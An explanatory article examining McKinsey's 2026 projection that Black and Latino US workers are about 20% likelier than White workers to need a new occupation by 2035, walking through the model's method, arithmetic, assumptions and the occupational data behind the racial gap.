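# McKinsey's projection that Black and Latino workers are likelier to need new careers by 2035

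## What did McKinsey report in November 2026?

In November 2026 the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, a research unit of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published projections of how artificial intelligence (AI) and other automation could change work in the United States by 2035, particularly for Black, Latino and rural Americans. McKinsey projects that Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers to have to take up an entirely new occupation by 2035, according to *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (Gioino, 2026), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*.

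The 20% figure compares two groups' chances of needing a new occupation. It does not mean that 20 in every 100 Black or Latino workers will need one; McKinsey expects only about 7% of all US employees, or 11 million people, to do so. Both the 11 million figure and the racial gap are forecasts. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the national study behind the finding, describes its estimates as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change".

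### The report and its publisher

McKinsey's report is titled *Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI*. Gioino dates its release to November 20, while EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026) gives November 19. The earlier date is more likely, because the EconoTimes article was online by 10:18 UTC on November 20, or 5:18 a.m. in New York. Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, gave *Fortune* a statement about the research.

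McKinsey & Company is a global management consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI, among other services. One of its research units, the McKinsey Global Institute, studies economies and labor markets. It published *Workforce in motion*, a study of the whole US workforce, on September 29, 2026. Two months later, another unit, the Institute for Economic Mobility, used the same projections to examine how the effects would differ by race and place.

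McKinsey launched the second, younger institute in 2020 as the Institute for Black Economic Mobility. For its first five years it worked on subjects such as affordable housing, schooling and race in the workplace, and published nearly 60 pieces of research. It then dropped "Black" from its name and added Latino and rural Americans to its remit. McKinsey said it made the change because the three groups face similar obstacles, and because those obstacles hold back the wider economy as well as the people who face them. It counts more than 150 million Americans in the three groups. Shelley Stewart III and JP Julien lead the institute, while Lucy Pérez heads the Latino work and Nora Gardner the rural work. The institute also tries to get companies and governments to act on its research, through conferences, paid consulting and pro bono projects.

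Many rural Americans are Black or Latino, and the institute has said it wants to study Black life in rural communities. The November report uses white, Asian and urban workers as points of comparison. The 20% figure covers only race and ethnicity, but the rural results are similar in direction. Physical tasks make up 34% of rural workers' hours, compared with 28% for urban workers, according to EconoTimes. Rural workers also hold 28% of jobs as postal mail carriers and dishwashers, although rural areas have about a seventh of the country's population.

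### Where the numbers come from

McKinsey combined three sources, according to EconoTimes. The first is the McKinsey Global Institute's research on what technology could do and how soon employers might use it. The second is data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs and wages by occupation. The third is the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau that records each respondent's occupation, race, Hispanic origin and place of residence.

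McKinsey analyzed work at the level of activities, since technology may take over some of an occupation's tasks and leave others alone. A dishwasher's job includes loading machines, scrubbing pots, carrying crates and mopping the floor, and a robot that can load the machines may be useless for mopping. McKinsey mapped such activities across about 900 occupations, then compared its projected demand for labor in 2035 with demand in 2025.

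That comparison gives a result for each occupation. Getting a result for a group of people also requires knowing which jobs they do. If demand for dishwashers falls, the decline affects rural workers more than urban ones because rural workers hold a disproportionate share of those jobs. EconoTimes explains the differences between racial groups the same way. The projected adoption of automation is similar across the groups, but its effects differ because they work in different occupations.

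The 20% describes groups, not individuals. On this account, a Black dishwasher and a White dishwasher face the same projected fall in demand. If employers laid off Black workers first or passed them over for new jobs, that would add to any gap explained by differences in occupation. Gioino describes McKinsey's projections of each group's working hours as based on today's jobs, which means they assume that each group's current mix of occupations will continue. If the mix for Black and Latino workers changes before 2035, as people switch occupations or young workers enter different trades from their parents, the gap would also change, and could grow or shrink.

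### What the terms mean

McKinsey uses several ordinary words in a technical sense. *Automation* is the use of technology to do work that would otherwise take human effort. The term covers chatbots and other software as well as robots, and it doesn't imply that anyone loses a job. The effect on workers depends on what the employer does with the time that automation frees, and McKinsey distinguishes two outcomes.

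*Displacement* is automation that reduces an employer's need for labor. *Augmentation* is automation that supports workers, who use the time it frees to produce more or take on new activities. Ramírez and colleagues open their study with the electronic spreadsheet, which did both. It did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day, so firms no longer needed the clerks they had employed to calculate by hand. Accountants who used the spreadsheet kept their jobs, and the judgment needed to interpret forecasts became more valuable once forecasts were easy to calculate.

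The definition of augmentation concerns how much labor an employer needs, not whether the work gets better, so a worker whose output doubles while her pay stays the same also counts as augmented.

*Labor demand* is the number of workers that employers need. McKinsey measures it in full-time equivalents, so two half-time cashiers count as one worker. This unit suits a model of the whole economy, but it doesn't distinguish one person losing a job from several people losing some of their hours.

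An *occupation* is a specific type of job. Dishwasher and restaurant cook are separate occupations, though both belong to the government's broad group for food preparation and serving. *Workforce in motion* covers 22 of the 23 such groups, leaving out the military. The 20% refers to occupations rather than these groups, and there are about 900 occupations, so the differences between them can be small.

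An *occupational transition* is a worker's move into a different occupation after demand for the old one has declined. A hand packer whose warehouse installs packing robots makes a transition if she becomes a forklift driver, even for the same employer, but not if she finds another packing job across town. Headline writers call this "a new career", which fits a packer who becomes a nurse much better than one who becomes a forklift driver, but McKinsey counts both kinds of move.

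### Why it is not a count of layoffs

Needing a new occupation and being laid off can each happen without the other. An employer who needs fewer packers can dismiss some of them, or can wait for people to retire or resign and not replace them, in which case the occupation shrinks without layoffs. Ramírez and colleagues expect the aging of the population to matter a good deal over the decade. In their base estimate, the United States has more jobs in 2035 than now and fewer workers to fill them. Some workers will anticipate their occupation's decline and leave early, and they also count as having made a transition. Companies also lay people off every month for reasons such as a lost contract or a merger, and many of these people return to the same occupation elsewhere.

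According to Gioino, McKinsey projects that total working hours will grow between 2025 and 2035 for Black, Latino, White and Asian workers, though more slowly for the first two groups. McKinsey describes demand shifting from some occupations to others, not mass unemployment among Black and Latino workers. A larger share of Black and Latino workers start out in the occupations where demand is falling. How well those workers fare depends on whether they can move into the growing jobs, and at what pay.

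### Why it is not a measure of exposure to AI

*Exposure* is a looser term than those above. It usually means how much of a job's work AI could do or affect. Estimates of exposure tend to be large because they include everything that is technically possible. In November 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technologies could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm meant this as a measure of the technical potential to automate tasks, not a forecast of lost jobs. McKinsey's 2026 projection is that automation could reduce current work hours by about 21% by 2035. The gap between the two figures illustrates that people often keep doing tasks a machine could do, because of cost, habit, regulation or the trouble of reorganizing the work.

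Workers who are more exposed to AI can also be less likely to need a new occupation. Monroe (2025) found in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* that exposure rises with wages, though this depends on how people use AI. The pattern is unsurprising, since much well-paid work consists of reading, writing and analysis. Yet McKinsey projects that the need to change occupation will be 7.6 times as common among lower-wage workers as among higher-wage ones. Both can be true, since a lawyer may use AI for much of the day and remain a lawyer, while a warehouse may need half as many packers even if none of them has ever used a chatbot.

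The same divergence appears across racial groups. McKinsey expects technology to take over about the same share of work in every group, but it expects a larger share of Black and Latino workers' automated hours to end in displacement. A caption in Gioino's article misleadingly describes the jobs "most exposed to AI" as predominantly Black and Latino, although the article itself explains that the difference lies in what happens to the work after automation.

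### Why an institute for economic mobility takes this up

*Economic mobility* usually refers to people's chances of moving up or down in income, relative to their parents or their own earlier position. The institute uses a broader definition. Writing for the institute in August, Ellsworth, Julien and colleagues (2026) adopted a framework from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization. It has three parts, of which only the first is easy to measure: economic success, dignity and belonging, and power and autonomy.

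The November report cites what is probably the best-known estimate of the share of American children who grow up to earn more than their parents did. It comes from Opportunity Insights, a research center that the Harvard economist Raj Chetty directs. In *The fading American dream* (2017), Chetty, Grusky and colleagues compared the household incomes of children and their parents at age 30, adjusted for inflation. About 90% of children born in 1940 had a higher household income than their parents had at that age, compared with about 50% of those born in the 1980s.

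Slower economic growth explains part of the fall, but the distribution of that growth explains more. Opportunity Insights' *National Trends* reports that more than two-thirds of the decline would disappear if the same growth had been shared more equally among households. An institute that cares about mobility therefore has reason to ask who gains from AI as well as how much the economy gains.

These mobility figures are background to the projection but do not support it. They cover the country as a whole and do not compare racial groups. They also stop with people born in the 1980s, who turned 30 before generative AI reached the workplace, so AI had no part in the decline.

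Ellsworth and colleagues report 2024 household incomes of $56,706 for Black households, $72,574 for Latino households and $87,572 for White households. In their April 2026 survey of 30,119 adults, 47% of Black and 45% of Latino respondents described themselves as financially vulnerable or struggling to meet basic needs, compared with 37% of White respondents. Changing occupation can mean months of training or a period on lower pay, which is harder for households with little money to spare.

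The institute is also concerned about ownership and the new industries. Private investment in AI reached nearly $345 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which the report cites. McKinsey expects fields such as AI software, semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology to attract much of this investment over the next 20 years, along with the jobs and wealth it creates. White workers are already 30% to 50% more likely than Black and Latino workers to be employed in those fields, Gioino reports.

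## How does the model get from automation to 11 million workers changing occupation?

The projection by race takes its forecast for each occupation from *Workforce in motion*, so an error in the national model would carry over into the comparison between groups. Ramírez and colleagues start with the tasks in each occupation. They estimate how much of the work technology can do, how much of it employers will automate by 2035, how often that will reduce the need for staff, and how much new demand for labor the economy will generate. From these estimates they calculate how many workers will change occupation.

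In McKinsey's base case, technology takes over more than half of current work hours by 2035. For most of those hours, it supports the worker. For the rest, about 21% of all current hours, employers no longer need people. That amounts to about 36 million full-time jobs, while growth creates demand for about 41 million. After gains and losses within each occupation offset each other, about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, have to change occupation.

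### From tasks to automated hours

After splitting each occupation into activities, McKinsey assesses which of them technology can do. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of work hours. To reach that figure, the team compared the abilities of current technologies, including some demonstrated only in laboratories, with the proficiency a person needs for each task. María Jesús Ramírez and Diego Castresana worked on that report and then wrote *Workforce in motion* with three colleagues, so the 2026 study probably uses a similar test.

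Software could do tasks that fill 44% of work hours, and robots another 13%. Yee and colleagues count only paid work, so a robot that helps someone look after a parent at home doesn't affect the estimate. Software accounts for most of the total partly because about two-thirds of paid hours involve no physical work. In 2025 the researchers judged that robots still lacked the dexterity and awareness of their surroundings to do most of the physical work.

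Yee and colleagues say that when employers automate a task depends partly on labor costs, installation costs, development time and public policy. Advanced humanoid robots cost $150,000 to $500,000 each in 2025, and the price would have to fall to roughly $20,000 to $50,000 before employers bought them on a large scale. A restaurant is unlikely to replace a worker who washes dishes with a machine that costs several times her annual pay.

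Ramírez and colleagues therefore project how far adoption will have gone by 2035. The "more than half" in their base case is an average, and the share varies widely between occupational groups. It is about 80% in office and administrative support, according to another *Fortune* article, *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035* (Estrada, 2026). McKinsey expects AI to assist workers more often than it replaces them in management and law, where judgment and accountability matter more.

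### From automated hours to jobs

McKinsey then splits the automated hours into displacement and augmentation, and expects displacement mainly in tasks that are standardized, easy to check and low-stakes. Gioino reports that 36% to 41% of automated hours end in displacement, depending on the racial group. The published figures are consistent with each other. If displacement accounts for 21% of all hours and about 38% of automated hours, automation must cover about 55% of all hours, which matches "more than half". And 21% of a workforce of about 170 million is about 36 million.

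Ramírez and colleagues forecast new demand separately. They expect an aging population and rising living standards to increase demand for work that is hard to automate, much of it in health care. They expect the AI boom and infrastructure renewal to require more construction workers and technical staff. They also allow for jobs AI will create that nobody can yet describe.

An occupation shrinks in the model if it loses more work to automation than it gains from new demand. Most of the decline is in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs.

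### An illustration with invented numbers

In an invented example, parcel depots employ 1,000 full-time clerks. They spend their time answering tracking questions (the equivalent of 300 full-time clerks), entering addresses (200), settling claims for lost parcels (250), and lifting and sorting (250). Software can answer all the questions, enter all the addresses, and do the paperwork for claims, which takes the time of 100 clerks. Robots can do the lifting and sorting. Technology could therefore do the work of 850 clerks.

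The robot is too expensive, however, and some small depots never buy the software. By 2035 automation covers the work of only 550 clerks. The depots no longer need 350 of them. They keep the other 200 and have them spend the freed time tracing missing parcels, which counts as augmentation. Online shopping grows and creates work for another 150 clerks. Demand ends up at 800 clerks, so 200 need a different occupation.

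The depots also employ 1,000 delivery planners. Automation displaces 150 planners' worth of work, but growth in parcels creates demand for 400 more planners, so no planner has to leave.

| Invented occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Displaced | New demand | Jobs in 2035 | Workers who need a new occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel clerk | 1,000 | 350 | 150 | 800 | 200 |
| Delivery planner | 1,000 | 150 | 400 | 1,250 | 0 |
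| Both | 2,000 | 500 | 550 | 2,050 | 200 |

Automation displaces 500 jobs' worth of work here, but only 200 people need a new occupation. Although the depots have more jobs than before, the 200 clerks still have to change occupation because most of the new jobs are for planners.

### Why 36 million becomes 11 million

The 36 million figure includes displaced work in every occupation, even those that grow, and much of it is small parts of jobs. If software cuts the nursing time each patient needs by a tenth, it displaces a tenth of the nursing work, but a hospital with more patients may still hire more nurses.

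For each occupation, the calculation is:

Demand in 2035 = demand in 2025 − displaced work + new demand

The simplest reading of McKinsey's definition of an occupational transition is that when demand for an occupation falls, the size of the fall is the number of workers who have to leave it. The total number of transitions is then the sum of these falls.

On that reading, the published totals imply that new demand in the same occupations offsets about 25 million of the 36 million displaced jobs, leaving 11 million. The growing occupations must then gain about 16 million jobs, enough to replace those 11 million and add 5 million more.

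People who stay in their occupation will often do different work. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that over 70% of workers could spend more than 15% of their working time on new tasks.

### Moves between occupational groups

McKinsey also estimates that 770,000 workers a year will have to move from one occupational group to another, such as from retail to health care. Eric Kutcher and Tanguy Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, distinguish this figure from the 11 million. Both are senior partners at the firm, and Catlin co-wrote the study.

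The 11 million transitions over the decade average 1.1 million a year. Of these, 70% are moves between occupational groups, which come to 770,000 a year or 7.7 million over the decade. The remaining 3.3 million workers change occupation within the same group. For example, a data entry clerk who becomes a customer service representative stays in office and administrative support.

Press accounts have confused the two figures. Estrada writes that about 770,000 workers a year may need to change occupations. That figure leaves out moves within a group, so it understates the annual total by 30%. *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026), a short item on the news site Semafor, attributes all 11 million transitions to AI. McKinsey's model also includes other automation, and its result depends partly on where new demand arises.

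Kutcher and Catlin say that 770,000 workers a year is 3.6 times the historical rate, which implies a past rate of about 214,000, or one worker in 800. That is too few to count everyone who changes occupation, such as a waiter who takes an office job. McKinsey is probably measuring the net shift of workers between groups, so that moves in opposite directions cancel out. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that 3.6 times as many people will change fields as do now.

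Workers in the country have recently changed occupations on this scale. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026), citing the study, reports that about 788,000 workers a year made similar switches between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage. This precedent is encouraging, but Kutcher and Catlin note that the pandemic surge lasted a year or two, and they expect the coming one to last at least a decade.

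### What the range covers

McKinsey projects between 6 million and 16 million transitions, or about 4% to 10% of employees. Ramírez and colleagues attribute this range to the pace of adoption and the effect of automation on labor demand. In the parcel example, the pace of adoption is how many depots buy the software, and the effect on labor demand is how much of the automated work those depots no longer need clerks to do.

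McKinsey's explanation of the range does not mention new demand, which can matter as much as automation. If online shopping stopped growing, 350 parcel clerks would have to leave instead of 200, even with the same automation. The uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 6 million to 16 million, and McKinsey attaches no probability to that range.

Retirements can reduce the number of clerks who have to change occupation. If 120 of the 1,000 clerks retired and the depots replaced none of them, the occupation could shrink by 200 with only 80 people having to move. If the depots hired school leavers into some of the vacated jobs, more of the existing clerks would have to go. Ordinary turnover has a similar effect to retirement, since some clerks would have left for other occupations anyway.

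The summary and glossary of *Workforce in motion* do not specify whether Ramírez and colleagues subtract retirements or ordinary turnover before arriving at 11 million. Under their definition, a clerk who retires has not made a transition. A model that only adds up the falls in demand would still count her job, and so overstate how many people have to change occupation. The error could be large, because a substantial part of any workforce retires within ten years.

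The summary refers readers to a technical appendix for its assumptions. It gives no year-by-year path for adoption, no formula for turning automated hours into displaced jobs, and no breakdown of the 41 million by source of demand. *Agents, robots, and us* fills only part of this gap, because its account of method covers what technology can do, not how many workers employers will need.

### Will employers adopt the technology that fast?

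The base case depends on rapid adoption. In it, automation covers about 55% of current work hours by 2035, nearly the share that technology could in theory have automated in 2025. Yet Yee and colleagues warned that adoption might take decades, noting that electricity took more than 30 years to spread and industrial robots took a similar time.

Of their precedents, cloud computing counts most against a fast forecast. It lets companies rent computing power and software over the internet, and it has been widely available since the mid-2000s, but as recently as 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications that way. Companies can rent AI over the internet too, so they won't necessarily adopt it quickly just because they don't need to build new machinery.

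The projection is easier to defend if technology keeps improving. If it could do 80% of current work by 2035, employers would need to have adopted only about two-thirds of what was possible to reach 55%. Yee and colleagues based their 57% on the technology of 2025 and said the figure would need regular updating. Even so, the pace is fast by the standards of McKinsey's earlier work. *A new future of work*, its study of Europe and the United States, projected that automation could take over up to 30% of hours by 2030 in a middle scenario. Going from 30% to 55% by 2035 would mean automating another quarter of all work hours in five years.

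McKinsey has a commercial interest in the subject because companies that expect their rivals to adopt AI quickly have more reason to buy its advice. The McKinsey Global Institute says that McKinsey's partners fund all of its research and that no business or government commissions any of it. This rules out a paying client with a stake in the findings, but McKinsey's own business could still influence the research.

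The speed of automation matters because workers need time to change occupation. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three possible paths for AI up to 2030. The institute has ties to the AI developer Anthropic. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. On the middle path, cognitive employment falls by 4%, close to what the median American adult in their survey expects. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

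McKinsey's base case assumes that technology takes over a similar proportion of work as in the extreme scenario, but the base case covers all work and allows until 2035 for the change. Even 16 million transitions could be too few if AI spread as fast as in the extreme scenario, while 11 million would probably be too many if it followed the modest scenario for most of the decade.

### Will the new demand appear?

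McKinsey's 2025 study did not address whether new jobs would absorb displaced workers, as the website Market Realist noted. *Workforce in motion* answers that question with its forecast of 41 million jobs. This forecast is harder to test than the automation estimates. Researchers can compare software with the tasks people do now, but they cannot observe what people will pay for in 2035 or the jobs that AI has yet to create.

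The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the labor market to grow by 3.5% and the economy by 22% between 2025 and 2035, according to Josh Bersin's *US Workforce In 2035* (2026), an article for personnel managers. McKinsey projects a net gain of 5 million jobs, about 3% of the workforce, so the two forecasts nearly agree on employment. This agreement supports only the net figure, because a gain of 5 million could also come from losing 10 million jobs and adding 15 million, in which case far fewer people would have to change occupation.

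McKinsey's job projection is harder to reconcile with the forecast for economic growth. If McKinsey is right about displacement, employers could produce today's output with 79% of today's labor. Producing 22% more, as forecast, would then take 1.22 × 0.79, or about 96% of today's labor. Demand would fall by about 6 million jobs instead of rising by 5 million. By the same arithmetic, the economy would have to grow by about 30% to create all the jobs McKinsey expects.

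This calculation is rough. It assumes that every dollar of output requires the same amount of labor, but a shift toward labor-intensive services such as elder care would create more jobs for the same growth. It also ignores augmentation, which would reduce the number of jobs by letting each remaining worker produce more. Still, it shows that McKinsey's two totals depend on each other, because automation on this scale is compatible with rising employment only if people buy much more or spending shifts toward labor-intensive work.

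McKinsey defends its forecast mainly by arguing that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, also created occupations that nobody had foreseen. Richard Florida, an urban scholar who was not involved in the study, made a similar argument to *Fortune*. He said that most Americans once worked in agriculture and about 1% do now. His example shows that an economy can replace most of its jobs, but that change took generations, and McKinsey's forecast covers ten years.

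The aging of the population gives McKinsey a stronger argument. According to Gioino, McKinsey writes that "the next decade's challenge is mobility, not scarcity". Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, also projects that retirements will shrink the US labor force until 2033, assuming net immigration of 410,000 a year. Employers may then struggle to fill existing jobs, and some of the additional 5 million that McKinsey projects could remain vacant. But retirements also create openings for displaced workers, even where total demand does not grow. Health care, where McKinsey expects much of the new demand, already employs a large share of older workers, so hospitals and clinics will have to replace many of their current staff as well as fill new posts.

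## Why would more of Black and Latino workers' work be displaced?

McKinsey expects automation to take over a similar share of every racial group's hours. But Gioino reports that 40% of Black workers' automated hours and 41% of Latino workers' end in displacement, compared with 37% for White workers and 36% for Asian workers.

The table converts these shares into hours, assuming that automation covers 55% of each group's work, as the national base case implies.

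| Group | Share of automated hours displaced | Share of automated hours augmented | Hours displaced per 100 worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 41% | 59% | 22.6 |
| Black | 40% | 60% | 22.0 |
| White | 37% | 63% | 20.4 |
| Asian | 36% | 64% | 19.8 |

Augmentation is more common than displacement for all the groups, so they have more in common than the headlines suggest. McKinsey's percentages are whole numbers, so the 3-point gap between Black and White workers could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points before rounding.

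In relative terms, the share of work displaced is 8% higher for Black workers than for White workers and 11% higher for Latino workers. Both figures are well below the 20% difference in the need for a new occupation. They can differ because displaced hours force people out of an occupation only if it shrinks overall, so the need for a new occupation depends on which occupations lose hours as well as how many they lose.

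### What makes a task likely to be displaced

According to Gioino, McKinsey considers tasks most likely to be displaced when they are standardized, easy to check and low-stakes. Its example is answering a routine billing question, in contrast to adjusting a patient's medication dose.

A customer who asks why her phone bill went up by $12 is probably asking what thousands of others have asked. Software can look up the charge and check its answer against the account record, and a mistake costs the company a refund. So the company can let software answer such questions and employ fewer people.

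The right dose of a drug depends on the patient's kidneys, her other medicines and how she has responded so far. A mistake may be discovered only after it has harmed her, and somebody has to be accountable for it. A hospital may use software to suggest the dose, but it will still want a clinician to decide. If the suggestion saves five minutes, the clinician can spend them with another patient.

The same rule applies to physical tasks. Putting one bottle of shampoo in one box is standardized, a scale can check the result, and the seller can replace a broken bottle. Helping a frail man out of bed isn't standardized, no simple measurement can check the result, and a mistake can injure him permanently.

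According to Gioino, tasks like the billing question make up a larger share of Black and Latino workers' hours. McKinsey attributes the racial difference mainly to this.

The rule concerns tasks and doesn't by itself show what will happen to an occupation. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this depends on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. Workers may gain if software takes over the easy part of their job, because the remaining work is harder and pays more. If software takes over the hard part, more people can do the job and the occupation may grow. Satellite navigation had this effect on driving for hire, because drivers no longer need to know the city's streets.

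On this argument, not every occupation exposed to AI will shrink. Black and Latino people each hold more than a quarter of taxi-driving jobs. If automation makes more occupations easy to enter in this way, some of the racial gap could appear in pay instead of in the number of people who need a new occupation.

### Which occupations account for the gap?

Mail sorting is the most extreme case McKinsey cites. According to EconoTimes, the firm projects that demand for postal mail sorters and processors will fall by more than 50% between 2025 and 2035. Black workers hold 37% of these jobs, about three times their share of the workforce.

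The share is higher still, at 43.5% in 2025, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual tables, *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. McKinsey's 37% probably comes from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Data USA's *Postal service mail sorters, processors, & processing machine operators*, which presents Census Bureau data, gives 36.9% for 2022. The Census survey is much larger, so its figure is probably more reliable for such a small occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 52,000 mail sorters, and it gives no racial breakdown for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers.

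The occupation is also too small to explain much of the national gap. Data USA puts the number of mail sorters in 2024 at 56,846, of whom about 21,000 would be Black at McKinsey's percentage. If half the jobs disappeared, Black workers would hold roughly 10,000 fewer of them, or one for every 2,000 Black people in work. Some of the workers in those jobs would retire anyway, since about 12% of all mail sorters were aged 55 to 59 in 2024.

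Hand packing employs far more people, 582,000 in 2025. McKinsey finds that Latino workers hold 43% of these jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce. The Bureau puts the Latino share at 46.3% and the Black share at 20.2%, which is also well above average.

Most of the racial difference probably comes from larger occupations that get less attention. The table gives the Bureau's 2025 figures for some occupations in office support, sales and transportation, where Ramírez and colleagues expect most of the decline. McKinsey may not expect every one of these occupations to shrink.

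| Occupation | People employed | Black share | Latino share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal mail sorters | 52,000 | 43.5% | 16.1% |
| Hand packers and packagers | 582,000 | 20.2% | 46.3% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 1,696,000 | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Hand laborers and freight movers | 2,203,000 | 19.7% | 30.1% |
| Cashiers | 2,490,000 | 17.2% | 26.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,600,000 | 17.7% | 22.5% |
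| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1,254,000 | 8.4% | 16.2% |
| General secretaries and assistants | 1,491,000 | 8.4% | 17.8% |

Black people make up 12.7% of all workers. If they held only that share of jobs as stockers, freight movers, cashiers and customer service representatives, about 510,000 fewer Black people would work in those four occupations. By the same measure, 16,000 fewer would work as mail sorters.

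Bookkeeping clerks and general secretaries are exceptions to the pattern. Much of their work is routine, but Black workers hold a smaller share of these jobs than of jobs overall. If AI reduced demand for bookkeepers and secretaries faster than for cashiers and packers, the gap between Black and White workers would be smaller than McKinsey projects.

Gioino and EconoTimes both report that Black workers are overrepresented, relative to their share of the whole workforce, in all six occupations with the steepest projected declines. Neither article names the six, but mail sorting is presumably one of them. The result is a little less striking given that Black workers are overrepresented in 25 of the 38 office and administrative occupations for which the Bureau gives a racial breakdown. If six of those 38 were picked at random, Black workers would be overrepresented in all six about 6% of the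 time. A steep percentage decline can also involve few people, as it does in mail sorting.

A cruder comparison uses whole fields of work. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 31% of Black workers were in sales, office support, or transportation and material moving, compared with 26% of White workers and 20% of Asian workers. Black workers were about 21% likelier than White workers to be in these fields, where McKinsey expects most of the decline. That is close to McKinsey's 20%, partly by luck, since some jobs in these fields will grow and others elsewhere will shrink. Still, it suggests that a gap of about this size follows from the fields people work in now, without elaborate assumptions about AI.

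These three fields explain less of Latino workers' higher displacement. Latino workers hold about 22% of the jobs in them and, by McKinsey's count, roughly 19% of all jobs. Part of their higher displacement probably comes from other work, such as food preparation, cleaning and factory production.

### How much can physical work explain?

Physical work takes up 39% of Latino workers' hours and 35% of Black workers' hours, compared with 26% for White workers. Even though robots are improving, this difference explains little of the gap in displacement if McKinsey's Duwain Pinder is right that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work".

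Suppose that employers displace a fixed share of automated physical hours and another fixed share of automated cognitive hours, whatever the race of the worker. Suppose also that automation reaches both kinds of work equally. Then:

Gap between two groups = difference in their physical share × difference between the two displacement rates

The share of work that is physical is 9 percentage points higher for Black workers than for White workers, and the share displaced is 3 points higher. Physical work would explain the whole 3-point gap if its displacement rate were about 33 points above the rate for cognitive work. For Latino workers, the difference would have to be about 31 points. Rates of 60% for physical work and 29% for cognitive work would almost exactly reproduce McKinsey's displaced shares of 37% for White workers, 40% for Black workers and 41% for Latino workers.

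Pinder's statement rules out a difference that large, though he didn't say what McKinsey would count as significant. If the rates differed by 5 points, physical work would explain roughly a sixth of each gap, or about half a point of the 3-point gap for Black workers and about two-thirds of a point of the 4-point gap for Latino workers.

EconoTimes reports that groups that do less physical work are more exposed to generative AI, and that employers more often use it to augment their work than to replace it. This is compatible with Pinder's statement because cognitive work includes both the billing question and the medication dose. Cognitive work could be displaced at the same average rate as physical work while White and Asian workers do more of the kind that AI supports. The Bureau's 2025 figures fit this explanation, with 60% of Asian workers and 44% of White workers in management, professional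 or related jobs, compared with 35% of Black workers.

Physical jobs vary just as much in how easily they can be automated. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, a news report on McKinsey's 2025 study, notes that about 70% of caregiving tasks still required a person. In fields such as construction and maintenance, physical tasks that robots could not yet perform took up more than 80% of the hours. Latino workers hold 55% of construction laborers' jobs and 65% of roofers' jobs, and Black workers hold 39% of nursing assistants' jobs. A hand packer's physical tasks are far easier to standardize than a roofer's.

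EconoTimes points out that robots need more capital and infrastructure than software. Employers might therefore automate a packer's work later than a billing clerk's, even if they eventually automate the same share of both jobs.

Similarly, rural workers' physical share is only 6 points above that of urban workers, so the same 5-point difference in displacement rates would add just 0.3 points to the displaced share of their automated hours. As with race, the particular jobs people do probably matter more. Some of the jobs that rural workers disproportionately hold are also held by many Black and Latino workers. McKinsey cites two such rural occupations, mail carriers and dishwashers. Black workers hold 25% of mail carrier jobs, and Latino workers hold 35% of dishwasher jobs.

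### Why do the groups hold different jobs?

Economists use the term *occupational segregation* for the tendency of different groups to work in different occupations. A common measure is the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to change occupation to match the other group's distribution. For Black and White workers the formula is:

D = ½ × Σ |bᵢ − wᵢ|

Here bᵢ is the share of Black workers who are in occupation i, and wᵢ is the share of White workers who are. The index is 0 if both groups have the same mix of jobs and 100% if they have no occupation in common.

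The formula gives about 16% for the Bureau's 22 broad occupational groups in 2025. Transportation and material moving employs 11.4% of Black workers and 6.7% of White workers, while management employs 8.8% of Black workers and 13.6% of White workers. The index would be higher for detailed occupations, because a broad group can combine jobs with very different shares of Black workers. One group includes both airline pilots, who are 2% Black, and transit bus drivers, who are 32% Black. The Bureau's White category also includes many Latino workers, so the figure does not compare Black workers only with non-Latino White workers.

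Some of this segregation lowers the risk of having to change occupation. Healthcare support jobs employ 7.5% of Black workers and 2.8% of White workers, and McKinsey expects demand for healthcare to grow. But the pay is low. McKinsey's earlier article *Automation and the future of the African American workforce* found about 420,000 more Black nursing and home-health aides than the Black share of the workforce would predict, in jobs with a median wage of around $26,000.

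Schooling is one reason for the different mix of jobs. Software developers usually need a degree, and 5.4% of them are Black and 6.1% Latino. Many Black students who start such a degree don't finish it, according to *How Higher Education Contributes to Occupational Segregation by Race* (2022), an article in the *Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*. Only 10% of Black students who first declared a computer science major graduated in it in 2017, compared with nearly 29% of White students. In business the figures were 20% and 45%. These percentages don't separate students who switched majors from those who left college, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to teaching and how much to money.

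Degrees do not remove the difference. In *The Limits of Educational Attainment in Mitigating Occupational Segregation* (2023), Jardina, Blair and colleagues measured occupational segregation between Black and White workers from 1980 to 2019, separating those with a bachelor's degree from those without. They also simulated a race-neutral job market, which is a useful comparison because even a random allocation of jobs would leave some occupations with an uneven mix. They conclude that education can reduce segregation only to a limited extent.

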